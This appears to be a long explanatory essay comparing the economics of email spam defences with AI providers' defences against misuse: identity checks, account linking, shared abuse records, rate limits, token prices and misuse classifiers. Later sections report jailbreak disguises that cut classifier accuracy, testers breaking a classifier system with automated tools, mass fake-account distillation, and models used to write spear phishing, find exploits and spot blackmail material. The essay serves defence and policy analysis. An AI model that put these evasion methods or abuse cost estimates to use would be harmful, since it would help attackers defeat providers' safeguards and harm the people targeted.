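Phone verification raises the price of accounts more lastingly. A year later, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that Google accounts that had passed a phone check cost $85 to $500 per thousand. The table applies the rule to both studies, assuming that an abuser can use each account for ten days, that Twitter accounts cost 4 cents each throughout (researchers in the Twitter study saw no appreciable rise after the purge), and that all the Twitter accounts worked before the purge.

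| Accounts | Price each | Suspended on arrival | Cost of one that works | Must earn per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, before the purge | 4 cents | None (assumed) | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Twitter, just after | 4 cents | 90% | 40 cents | 4 cents |
| Twitter, two weeks later | 4 cents | 54% | 8.7 cents | 0.9 cents |
| Google, phone-verified | 8.5 to 50 cents | None | 8.5 to 50 cents | 0.85 to 5 cents |

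The purge made a working Twitter account ten times as expensive, but within two weeks the price had fallen to about twice its old level. Buyers who got replacements paid less, and merchants covered the difference. Another service's phone check kept its account prices in roughly the range that Twitter's reached for a few days, though the two services may not be directly comparable.

Merchants selling phone-verified Google accounts found a free texting service that gave out a new phone number for each solved CAPTCHA. They could use each number to get five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and use each of those to verify five Google accounts, so one CAPTCHA yielded 25 accounts. They could pay people 70 cents per thousand to solve the CAPTCHAs. The price of verified accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent.

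Google responded by assigning reputations to phone companies. Only 41 per cent of the accounts verified through Bandwidth.com, the carrier behind many of the free internet numbers, were good, against more than 90 per cent for each of the other most-abused carriers. In January Google blocked numbers that anyone could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and limited other internet numbers to one account each. Prices returned to their old level. When the team bought accounts again in April, the share verified with Bandwidth.com numbers had fallen from 80 per cent to 12 per cent, and merchants had started using internet phone services that Google hadn't seen before. Google's approach worked better than Twitter's purge, probably because finding another phone company is harder for a merchant than making up another username.

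A decade later, phone checks are still cheap to beat in many countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Passing a text-message check with a fake account cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but only 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so a merchant can recover the card's price by selling Facebook and Telegram verifications, then sell the rest for pennies. Quality varies by supplier, with one large supplier's numbers working for US Facebook accounts 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent.

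### Account records at model providers

API providers can use the same three methods, with the advantage that they see everything an account sends them and can tie it to a payment. But they have no "report spam" button, so they have to infer misbehaviour from the requests.

Like identity checks, the rule works best against abuse that needs many accounts, and faster detection makes that abuse more expensive. Suppose someone who wants to copy a model needs a million answers a day, and the provider's limits and detection hold each account to 1,000 a day. The copier then needs 1,000 working accounts at any time. At the earlier rough guess of $30 per verified identity, and ignoring the price of tokens, the copier spends $1,000 a day on replacements if accounts last 30 days, and $10,000 a day if they last three.

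The rule offers almost no protection against a profitable break-in. The Russian-speaking group described earlier wanted at least $1.5 million for one victim's data, and no plausible price for an account would have deterred it. The rule also would not stop someone seeking a single dangerous answer about a pathogen, because they may get it within the first hour.

Usage tiers are the API version of warming up. A new account can spend only a little, and the provider raises the limit as the account gets older and pays its bills. This keeps *v* low while the provider knows least about the account. But an account's age proves little, since the Twitter merchants could let thousands of accounts grow old at no cost. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes sites that still advertise "aged" accounts, alongside accounts that have already passed an identity check. Payment history is harder to fake, because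 1,000 accounts that have each spent $50 have cost somebody $50,000. It still doesn't stop a reseller, whose customers pay for the history, and neither payment history nor an identity check stops someone using a stolen key.

The remaining option is to link accounts to one another, so that a provider can treat 1,000 accounts held by one customer as a single customer. Providers can start by looking for shared payment cards, network addresses and registration habits. If Twitter's experience is a guide, these signals mostly expose careless operators. Twitter eventually suspended 57 per cent of the accounts the researchers had bought from sellers on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, who took little care to make the accounts look unrelated. It suspended 5 per cent of those bought from professional web shops.

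Requests may be harder to disguise than account details, because a spammer can buy a new name, card and network address for every account but still has to use the accounts to produce the spam. In December 2024, Anthropic published a tool for comparing requests, called Clio. Claude summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group for an analyst. In one case, this revealed a network of automated accounts writing spam to raise websites' search rankings. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke its rules, even though no single conversation did.

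Similar requests don't always come from one customer. A thousand small shops that use the same bookkeeping software will send almost identical instructions to the model, and so will a class of students with the same assignment. A provider that bans everyone who resembles a bad account makes the same mistake as a blocklist that includes a whole range of addresses because of one abusive tenant. It is safer to use similarity to select accounts for review, or to apply one spending limit to the group until somebody has reviewed it.

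### Sharing records between providers

An abuser banned by one model provider can open an account with another. In email, any server can look up a sender's record on a public list. Model providers share much less, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six companies take part so far: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. They may exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in models. "Threats" here means attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and the examples include "potential threat actors". Recipients may use the information only for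 safety and security, which includes building profiles of such actors.

The agreement therefore lets one member warn another about an attacker, but it is unclear how often this happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols among the things members have shared, but gives no number of abusers reported or accounts closed. The agreement covers only the most serious risks, so it probably excludes someone who runs romance scams through three providers in turn. The Forum plans to bring in other AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

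Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most concrete public example. It reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. It makes sense for sharing to begin with distillation, because that abuse harms the providers themselves the most. This sharing also needs the most scrutiny, because the companies sharing the records compete with the companies they want to keep out.

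A list that worked like a DNS blocklist would need an identifier that every provider recognizes. Every mail server sees the same network address for a given sender, but Anthropic can't identify a user from an OpenAI account number. Two providers could instead compare the personal information behind an account, such as a phone number, a payment card or a passport. In the European Union, data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing this information. Preventing fraud can be one, but the law has stricter rules for data about criminal offences, and a record that someone used a model to commit fraud comes close to that. Scrambling the phone numbers before comparing them helps less than one might expect, because a computer can scramble every possible phone number and look for the match.

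Competition law is the other obstacle. Rivals that agree to turn a customer away may face a boycott claim. The Frontier Model Forum says its procedures comply with antitrust law, but warns that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine sharing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work of this kind. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share threat information.

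Others doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a "ruse". Miller's legal analysis, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests. Much of this argument is about steps more drastic than sharing abuse records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), for example, asked its contributors about competitors who agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Such an agreement restricts competition far more directly than a warning that a certain card number was used to pay for a phishing campaign.

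Email blocklists offer a way to keep the risk small. The operator publishes an entry and the reason for it, and each mail administrator decides what to do. If model providers exchanged evidence the same way and each made its own decision about the customer, there would be no joint agreement to ban anyone. That would not settle every legal question, particularly where the customer is also a competitor, but it seems a better starting point than a common blacklist that every member has to obey.

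### When the provider bans the wrong customer

Twitter's purge provides rare evidence of how often a mass suspension hits real people. Users appealed only 0.08 per cent of the suspensions, and Twitter's staff judged 93 per cent of those appeals to be fraudulent as well. That works out to 800 appeals per million suspensions, about 56 of them from genuine users. On this basis Thomas and colleagues put the classifier's precision at 99.9942 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because this method counts genuine users as fake if they didn't appeal, whether they had lost interest in Twitter or didn't think an appeal would work.

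Appeals are slow because reviewers have to read so many fraudulent ones. Those 800 requests included about thirteen fraudulent ones for each real one. But a wrongly banned API customer may have a product that stops working as soon as the account closes, and can't wait weeks for a review.

Such a customer can start with the provider's own appeal process, if it has one, as Anthropic does. It helps to explain who the customer is, what the product does, and whether a key might have leaked, since the provider can't see these things from the requests. If the abuse came from a stolen key, the customer should cancel the key at once and tell the provider it was stolen. In the European Union, individuals can also ask for the personal data a company holds about them. They can usually demand that a human review a fully automated decision that affects them significantly, although it is debatable whether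 losing an API account is significant enough. A business may only be able to rely on its contract or switch to another provider.

Blocklist operators had to learn to handle mistakes in public, and most of what they learned would suit model providers. Lewis and Sergeant say operators should publish their reasons for listing, keep a record of every entry, and offer a way to request removal that the list itself doesn't block. An appeal form that requires logging in to the banned account doesn't meet this last requirement. If a detection method turns out to be faulty, they want the operator to remove everything it added, without waiting for each victim to complain. They also set a limit of seven days for a reply, which would be reasonable for a paying customer.

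Blocklists can remove a mail server with no questions asked because a server that goes back to sending spam does little harm before it is listed again. AI providers can't adopt this policy so directly. A provider could restore an account it suspected of writing spam at the lowest usage tier and watch it, but it couldn't take that risk with an account it suspected of working on a pathogen.

Shared records would make all of these mistakes more serious. A developer whom OpenAI wrongly bans can now move to Anthropic or Google, much as a small company can move its mail to a different server. If all three used the same record, one faulty match could shut the developer out of the leading closed models at once. A shared entry would therefore need to include its evidence and expire unless someone renewed it. Expiry matters especially when the entry is based on a phone number or network address, since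 both eventually pass to somebody else.

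## Making volume expensive: postage, rate limits and token prices

A reputation system acts on spammers once enough people have complained about them. Postage would act sooner, by making each message cost more than it earns. For a single message, the earlier formula for a spammer's income, less the cost of sending, comes down to

profit = *r* × *m* − *s*

where *r* is the fraction of sent messages that get past the filters and lead to a sale, *m* is again what the spammer makes on each sale, and *s* is the cost of sending one message. If the result is positive, however slightly, the spammer does best by sending as many messages as possible.

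Advertisers who use paper letters face a much larger *s*. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives rough figures of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and a response rate of about 2 per cent. Even the cheapest mailing then costs roughly $12 per response, which gives these advertisers a good reason, one that spammers lack, not to write to people who will never buy.

### What a million messages earned

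In 2008, *r* was the hard number to find. Kanich and colleagues knew of no well-documented measurement and concluded that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer". They measured *r* without sending any spam themselves, by taking over part of a botnet named Storm.

Storm's owners sent instructions from a few central servers through some hijacked computers to others, which sent the spam. The team infected eight of its own machines, which Storm accepted as relays, and changed the instructions passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Storm would have sent the messages anyway. The copied pharmacy let visitors fill a basket but showed an error when they tried to pay, so the "purchases" are attempts that the team assumed would have gone through.

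| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March–April 2008 | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

At about $100 a sale, 28 purchases bring in $2,800, or roughly $8 per million messages. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would exceed that revenue. The spammer received even less, since the affiliate programme usually kept at least half. Kanich and colleagues also cite an estimate of just under $80 per million for hiring someone to deliver spam. Anyone who paid close to that for this campaign would have lost most of the money, so Storm's owners were probably either sending spam for themselves or selling delivery for far less.

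On CCIED's *Spamalytics* web page, the team cautions against generalising from these campaigns, and its other results support that caution. Storm also sent fake greeting cards that tricked people into installing the botnet's software, and one in 265,000 of those messages infected a machine. With postage at a thousandth of a cent per message, each new machine would have cost Storm's owners $2.65, which they might well have been willing to pay.

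### Paying in computing time

Nobody was in a position to collect a charge that small, because email had no central operator. Collecting it would have required a payment system linking millions of independent servers, for sums far below the cost of processing a card payment. The objection to larger charges was their total cost. Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work* that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year, and noted that phone companies would welcome such a charge.

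Dwork and Naor's puzzles avoided money altogether. They would hardly bother someone writing a few emails but would overwhelm someone sending millions. The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997. It works like this:

1. The sender's program writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It puts the line through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that looks random.
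3. If the string doesn't start with enough zeros, the program changes the number and tries again.
4. The recipient's server does the calculation once to confirm the zeros. It also checks the address and the time, and refuses a stamp it has seen before.

Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. A stamp with 20 zero bits takes about a million attempts (2²⁰) to make and one to check, and it is valid for only one recipient.

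Laurie and Clayton used two methods to calculate how hard the puzzle should be. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. In 2004 a machine cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and they assumed that a spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and sellers of high-margin goods could afford to pay that again. At that price, a spammer earns the required $2 by sending 2,000 messages, so the puzzle has to take long enough to limit a machine to that many a day.

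They then supposed that spammers use hijacked computers, as many already did. These spammers don't pay for computing time, so the puzzle can only limit how much they send. Keeping spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine in a pool of a million to 250 messages a day.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which both limits seem to allow, but some people send far more, and in bursts. A hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night, while a legitimate user's computer may be on for only an hour to send a day's mail. Laurie and Clayton checked their limits against the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

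| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Room above average honest use | 8 times, allowing for spammers' faster machines | 4 times |
| Same limit per hour | 83 messages | 11 messages |
| Honest users who exceed the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The Storm measurements, published four years later, change the first column considerably. Laurie and Clayton allowed for a price of $1,000 per million messages, but Storm's pharmacy took in about $8 per million. To earn back even the $1 a day that a computer cost, a spammer with Storm's results would have had to send 125,000 messages from it daily. A puzzle lasting seven tenths of a second per message would have prevented that, and honest users would barely have noticed it. The second column doesn't change, because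 it never depended on what spam earns. Hijacked machines ruined computational postage, and according to a post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, Dwork came to agree.

Most replies to Laurie and Clayton proposed requiring proof of work from some senders and not others. Adam Back pointed out that a system could demand a stamp only for the first message between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, granted that this might change the numbers but thought it would add a lot of complexity, and held that puzzles could not be a complete solution alone. In practice, Back used Hashcash less ambitiously, to keep overzealous filters from blocking stamped mail, and did not require it of anyone. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring puzzles only for messages that a filter classified as spam.

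The most developed reply, *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007), sets puzzle difficulty by the sender's reputation. A new sender starts with a hard puzzle and moves to an easy one after several clean messages. If a filter catches the sender spamming, the hard puzzle returns for a while. In Liu's simulation, the puzzles took an average of 349 seconds for a spam message and 52 seconds for a legitimate one.

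Liu considers 52 seconds per message acceptable, but that allows only 69 messages an hour, and a limit of 83 already affected 5 per cent of the British users. The simulation also assumes a filter that recognises 99 per cent of spam and misjudges only 1 per cent of honest mail, and a mailbox provider with a filter that good could discard the spam instead.

### Tokens as postage

Model providers already charge a form of postage, which nobody managed to do for email. They charge because running the model costs money, whether or not the price deters anyone.

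The table shows the cost of writing a million different messages of 300 tokens each (a little over 200 words) at OpenAI's and Google's list prices for model output. Instructions cost extra, though with the cheapest model, 200 tokens of instructions per message would add only $20 per million messages.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of a million messages | Multiple of Storm's $8 revenue |
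|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, discounted rate | $0.25 | $75 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $150 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $1.50 | $450 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | $3,000 | 375 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $15,000 | 1,875 |

Token prices raise the cost of writing spam but not the cost of sending it. Even with the cheapest model, writing a new pill advertisement for every recipient is too expensive. But a spammer can generate a thousand versions with GPT-6 Luna for 15 cents and use a botnet to send each one to any number of people.

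AkiraBot wrote a new pitch for every website. At GPT-6 Luna's price, pitches for all 400,000 of its targets would cost $60, which two customers paying $30 a month would cover. Small operations may pay nothing, since Google offers limited free use of several models.

Token prices are also falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent, to $1.20 per million output tokens. The old price must have been about $6, so the million messages that now cost $150 on GPT-6 Luna would have cost about $1,800 on GPT-5.6 Luna before the cut. Axios describes fierce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, and further pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. A provider that raised its prices to discourage spammers would lose honest customers to its rivals, and the spammers could leave too.

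### When each message earns more

Individually written messages pay if enough extra people respond. Writing a million messages with GPT-6 Luna costs $150, so at $100 per sale, one message in 670,000 has to lead to a purchase to cover that cost. Storm's rate was one in 12.4 million, so the purchase rate has to be about 19 times as high as Storm's.

The best-known measurement is in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords or money, and *spear phishing* is phishing written for a particular person. The team built a tool that searches the web for information about a target, compiles a profile and uses it to write an email. They tested the tool on 101 people recruited mostly around universities. Of those who got an ordinary phishing email, 12 per cent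 clicked the link, compared with 54 per cent for the tool's emails and 54 per cent for emails by human experts. Researching and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did it for about four cents.

If AI-written text improved pill sales by the same factor of 4.5, Storm's revenue would rise from $8 per million messages to $36, still far less than $150. Phishing is more profitable because each victim is worth more. Heiding and colleagues assume that each victim yields $136 and each email costs five cents in total, so phishers need one email in 2,720 to succeed to cover the email costs. Phishers also have to recover the cost of building the tool, which the team estimates at 260 hours of work, or $16,120. In the team's middle scenario, they need a list of about 10,000 people to do so.

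That scenario probably overstates what phishing earns, because it uses the 2.35 per cent conversion rate from clicks to sales in legitimate online marketing. On the same assumptions, even the ordinary phishing email would earn 37 cents, more than 40,000 times what a Storm message earned. The participants had also signed up for a study and expected emails, so they were bound to click more often than strangers. Each group had only about 25 people. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which surveyed people on phishing emails containing different amounts of workplace detail, notes that earlier studies had mixed findings on how persuasive AI-written phishing is, and that cheaper messages need not be equally convincing.

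Most of the four cents probably pays for research. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents for generating one email from information already collected, at prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna would do the same job for less than a sixtieth of that cost, if its emails were good enough.

The fifth cent of Heiding and colleagues' estimated cost per email pays for domain names. Spam filters start blocking a domain after about 100 phishing emails, and a new one costs about $1. A phisher sending a million emails would therefore spend $10,000 on domains, far more than any cheap model charges for the text and 67 times what GPT-6 Luna charges. A one-cent stamp on every email would have cost the world $91 billion a year, but honest senders can keep their domains, so they don't pay to replace them. Filters and domain reputations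 thus charge abusers selectively, as the replies to Laurie and Clayton proposed to do with puzzles.

### When following up becomes cheap

Sending the first email is often the smallest part of the work in a fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, considers the scammer who promises a share of a fortune in return for an advance fee. The scammer has to talk anyone who answers into paying, which can take weeks, and that time is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying.

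Herley calls a target *viable* if attacking them yields a profit. Let *G* be the net gain from a viable target, *C* the cost of an attempt on anyone else, and *d* the share of people who are viable. Attacking everyone pays only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in a hundred is viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Spammers can write to everyone because their *C* is close to zero. The Nigerian scammer has a higher *C*, which explains the absurd emails. A story that most people find ridiculous discourages sceptics from replying, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

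A model that handles the conversation lowers *C*. Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 and talking to one respondent takes $50 of the scammer's time. At least one respondent in 41 must then pay for the scammer to break even. If a model handles the conversation for 50 cents, one in about 4,000 is enough, and the scammer can use a believable story that attracts sceptics as well. The 50-cent figure is invented, but not unreasonably low. The dating-app studio's model wrote up to about 94 messages per person in two weeks. On GPT-6 Luna, 94 messages of 300 tokens would cost about 1.4 cents, or perhaps 15 cents if the model reread the whole conversation before each reply.

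Cheaper follow-up can increase the number of victims more than proportionally. In Herley's model, making viable targets ten times rarer can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold. A factor of ten comes from having fewer viable targets, and a further factor of a hundred comes from the scammer having to be much choosier about whom to approach. When viable targets are rare, cutting the cost of an attempt to a tenth affects that choice almost exactly as much as making them ten times more common, so it could reverse the hundredfold part of the loss.

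Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to hacking. They estimate the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

Developing an attack used to take weeks of an expert's time, so attackers had to choose between one rich target and a crude attack on millions of people. Software with a few hundred users was safe mostly because it wasn't worth attacking.

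To see whether this still held, the team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to inspect 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It flagged 54 weaknesses, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for flaws of this type, so Carlini and colleagues thought attacks on such small extensions were very unlikely to be profitable yet. They expected that to change as models became cheaper. In their tests, GPT-4o mini already found passwords in old emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

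They also tried to increase the profit per victim. Given half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could have used. Reading all 150 employees' mail that way would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $20 a person. In another test, a model operated a bank's website to transfer $500 and used $3 of tokens. (The bank's real site would have asked for a second confirmation.)

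Higher prices mainly deter the attacks in these examples that earn the least. If models cost ten times as much, the extensions would be safe again for a while, but a thief who can take $500 from an account would still pay $30 to do it.

### Where limits on volume fail

Besides charging for use, providers set *rate limits*, which cap how many requests or tokens an account can use per minute or per day, and their servers refuse anything above the cap. Google gives paying customers higher limits than free users, and usage tiers favour proven accounts much as Liu wanted to favour proven senders.

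Limits on API accounts face the same problem that Laurie and Clayton found in the British logs. Legitimate use is uneven. A bookkeeping program may be idle for weeks and then sort a year's receipts in one evening, and an agent may need thousands of requests for a single programming task. A limit high enough never to restrict these customers is far above what many abusers need.

Copiers can get around a per-account limit by spreading distillation over many accounts. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, about 24,000 false accounts made 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. No provider could set its limit that low and stay in business. Even a lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account, which would make the service useless to almost everyone, would only have forced the copiers to open 160,000 accounts. At a rough guess of $30 per verified identity, those would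 cost $4.8 million. Token prices would not have stopped a large company either, since 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $800,000 at the price of GPT-6 Astra. Only a limit shared by all the linked accounts would have held the copiers back.

A stolen API key lets an abuser get around both token prices and rate limits. The key's owner pays for the tokens, just as the owner of a hijacked computer would have supplied the computing power to solve a spammer's puzzles, and the thief gets the high limit that the owner earned through good behavior. Customers can reduce the damage by paying in advance and keeping a small balance, as long as automatic top-ups are off.

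Neither measure would much hinder someone seeking help with a biological weapon. For a project as long as the bird-flu scientist's, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $150 even at GPT-6 Astra's price, much less than the laboratory work. Spread over a month, that is 100 answers a day, which is ordinary use.

### Which misuse depends on price

The table compares the four types of misuse using the figures above, and includes the estimated effect of every provider charging ten times as much.

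| Type | Cost of the model to the abuser | What success is worth | Effect of a tenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk content | $150 per million short pitches; about 4 cents per researched phishing email | About $8 per million for pills; perhaps $136 per phishing victim | Large. One phishing email in about 330 would have to succeed, up from one in 2,720. Influence campaigns on a fixed budget could buy a tenth as much text. |
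| Help with hacking | $90 per serious flaw in a little-used extension; $3 to operate a bank's website | From very little to millions of dollars | Large for small targets, negligible for rich ones |
| Rare catastrophic help | Perhaps $150 | Usually not measured in money | None |
| Theft of access or capability | Nothing with a stolen key; perhaps $800,000 to copy a model through false accounts | Income from resale, or a competing model | Small for a rich copier. Stolen keys would become more valuable. |

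Higher prices make stolen keys more valuable, which is a reason to be cautious about using price as a defence at all. People buy stolen access because it is cheaper than official access, so thieves can charge more when the official price rises. Some of the spammers and phishers who could no longer afford the official price would also start buying from thieves.

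## Filtering by content: spam filters and misuse classifiers

Identity checks, reputations and prices act on the sender and don't require reading the message. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, thought the best defence was to filter messages by their content. He reasoned that spammers had got round every other barrier but still had to deliver a sales pitch, so software that recognised the pitch would stop them.

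### Learning which words mean spam

Graham began by writing rules by hand. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of Graham's spam and misjudged 1.2 per cent of the legitimate mail. Further rules caught less and less, and stricter ones blocked more good mail. After six months Graham gave up on rules and let a program count words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *L* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

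*p* = (*b* / *B*) / (*b* / *B* + 2*g* / *L*)

A word that occurs 200 times in spam and 10 times in legitimate mail gets a score of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. Graham counts each legitimate use twice because, for most people, losing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving spam. A word found only in spam gets 0.99, a word found only in legitimate mail gets 0.01, and a new word gets 0.4.

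When a new message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5 and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*P* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …)

The filter treats a message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message containing both, the first product is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603 and the second is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, so *P* is 0.9603 / 0.9606, or 99.97 per cent. If the message also mentions the programming language Perl, which has a probability of 0.01 because it appeared only in Graham's legitimate mail, that word cancels "sexy" and *P* falls back to 97 per cent.

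*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that an improved version of Graham's spam filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. It had wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06 per cent, though Graham considered the sample too small to trust that figure. Much of the improvement came from tracking where a word occurred. A message with "free" in the subject line was spam 98 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when the word was in the body. A similar filter built by two researchers in 1998 caught only 92 per cent of spam. Graham thought their biggest mistake was ignoring the message headers, which contain the sender's details and the route the message took.

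### Adding the sender and the reader

Graham wanted everyone to have a personal filter, trained by a "delete-as-spam" button. Large mailbox providers kept the button but pooled their users' clicks. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Gmail did this around 2007. Clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" fed into each sender's reputation score, and mail from the worst senders went straight to the spam folder. For other senders, a learning system weighed the score together with the words in the message.

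The clicks were not fully reliable, because many users never click. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the system counts the unreported copies as legitimate, it will learn to classify the new spam as legitimate. Google had to choose its training examples carefully to avoid this.

Spammers misspelled words, broke them up with invisible code, padded messages with innocent text or put the whole pitch in a picture. These tricks worked best against a filter that nobody updated. A filter that kept learning soon treated a deliberate misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Taylor and colleagues saw phishing campaigns change their source and wording hourly, so filters had to learn fast. To avoid helping spammers practise, Google did not sort each user's spam folder by score. Sorting would have made mistakes easier to find, but it would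 also have shown spammers with test accounts how close each message had come to the inbox.

Filters also made the spam that got through less effective. Graham expected them to reduce spam to a neutral sentence and a link, which few people would click. In the earlier formula for a spammer's income, a good filter raises *f*, the share of messages stopped, and lowers *b*, the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale.

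### Filters for requests and answers

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks. Several providers therefore add *misuse classifiers*, separate programs that estimate whether a request or an answer breaks the rules. In Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier read the request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off midway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, so the company could respond to a new threat by amending the constitution and generating more examples.

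Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that system in three steps to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the original added 23 per cent to the cost of computing and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

1. A single classifier reads the answer together with the request, because a disguised answer may look harmless by itself.
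2. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't refuse anyone, so this stage can afford to be oversensitive.
3. A *probe* replaces the cheap classifier. It is a small calculation on the model's activations, the internal numbers that the model has to compute anyway in order to answer, and it costs almost nothing.

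| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious holes found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row is a later version of the original design. A "serious hole" is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The large fall in cost is hard to dispute. The last improvement in security is less certain, because it is based on five holes in 569,000 queries versus one in 198,000. Skilled testers working outside the main trial also used automated tools to break the third system completely.

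Like spammers, these attackers get worse results when they disguise their messages. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 per cent of the questions in a difficult science test. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions in two of the ways that had got past the old classifiers, its score dropped to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other.

Hacking is harder to filter because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tested probes on requests to Google's model. It set the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as serious as a missed attack, the same ratio Graham had in mind for email.

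| Test | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests that a model had disguised, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe alone for the clear cases and passing about 8 per cent to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlap, and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

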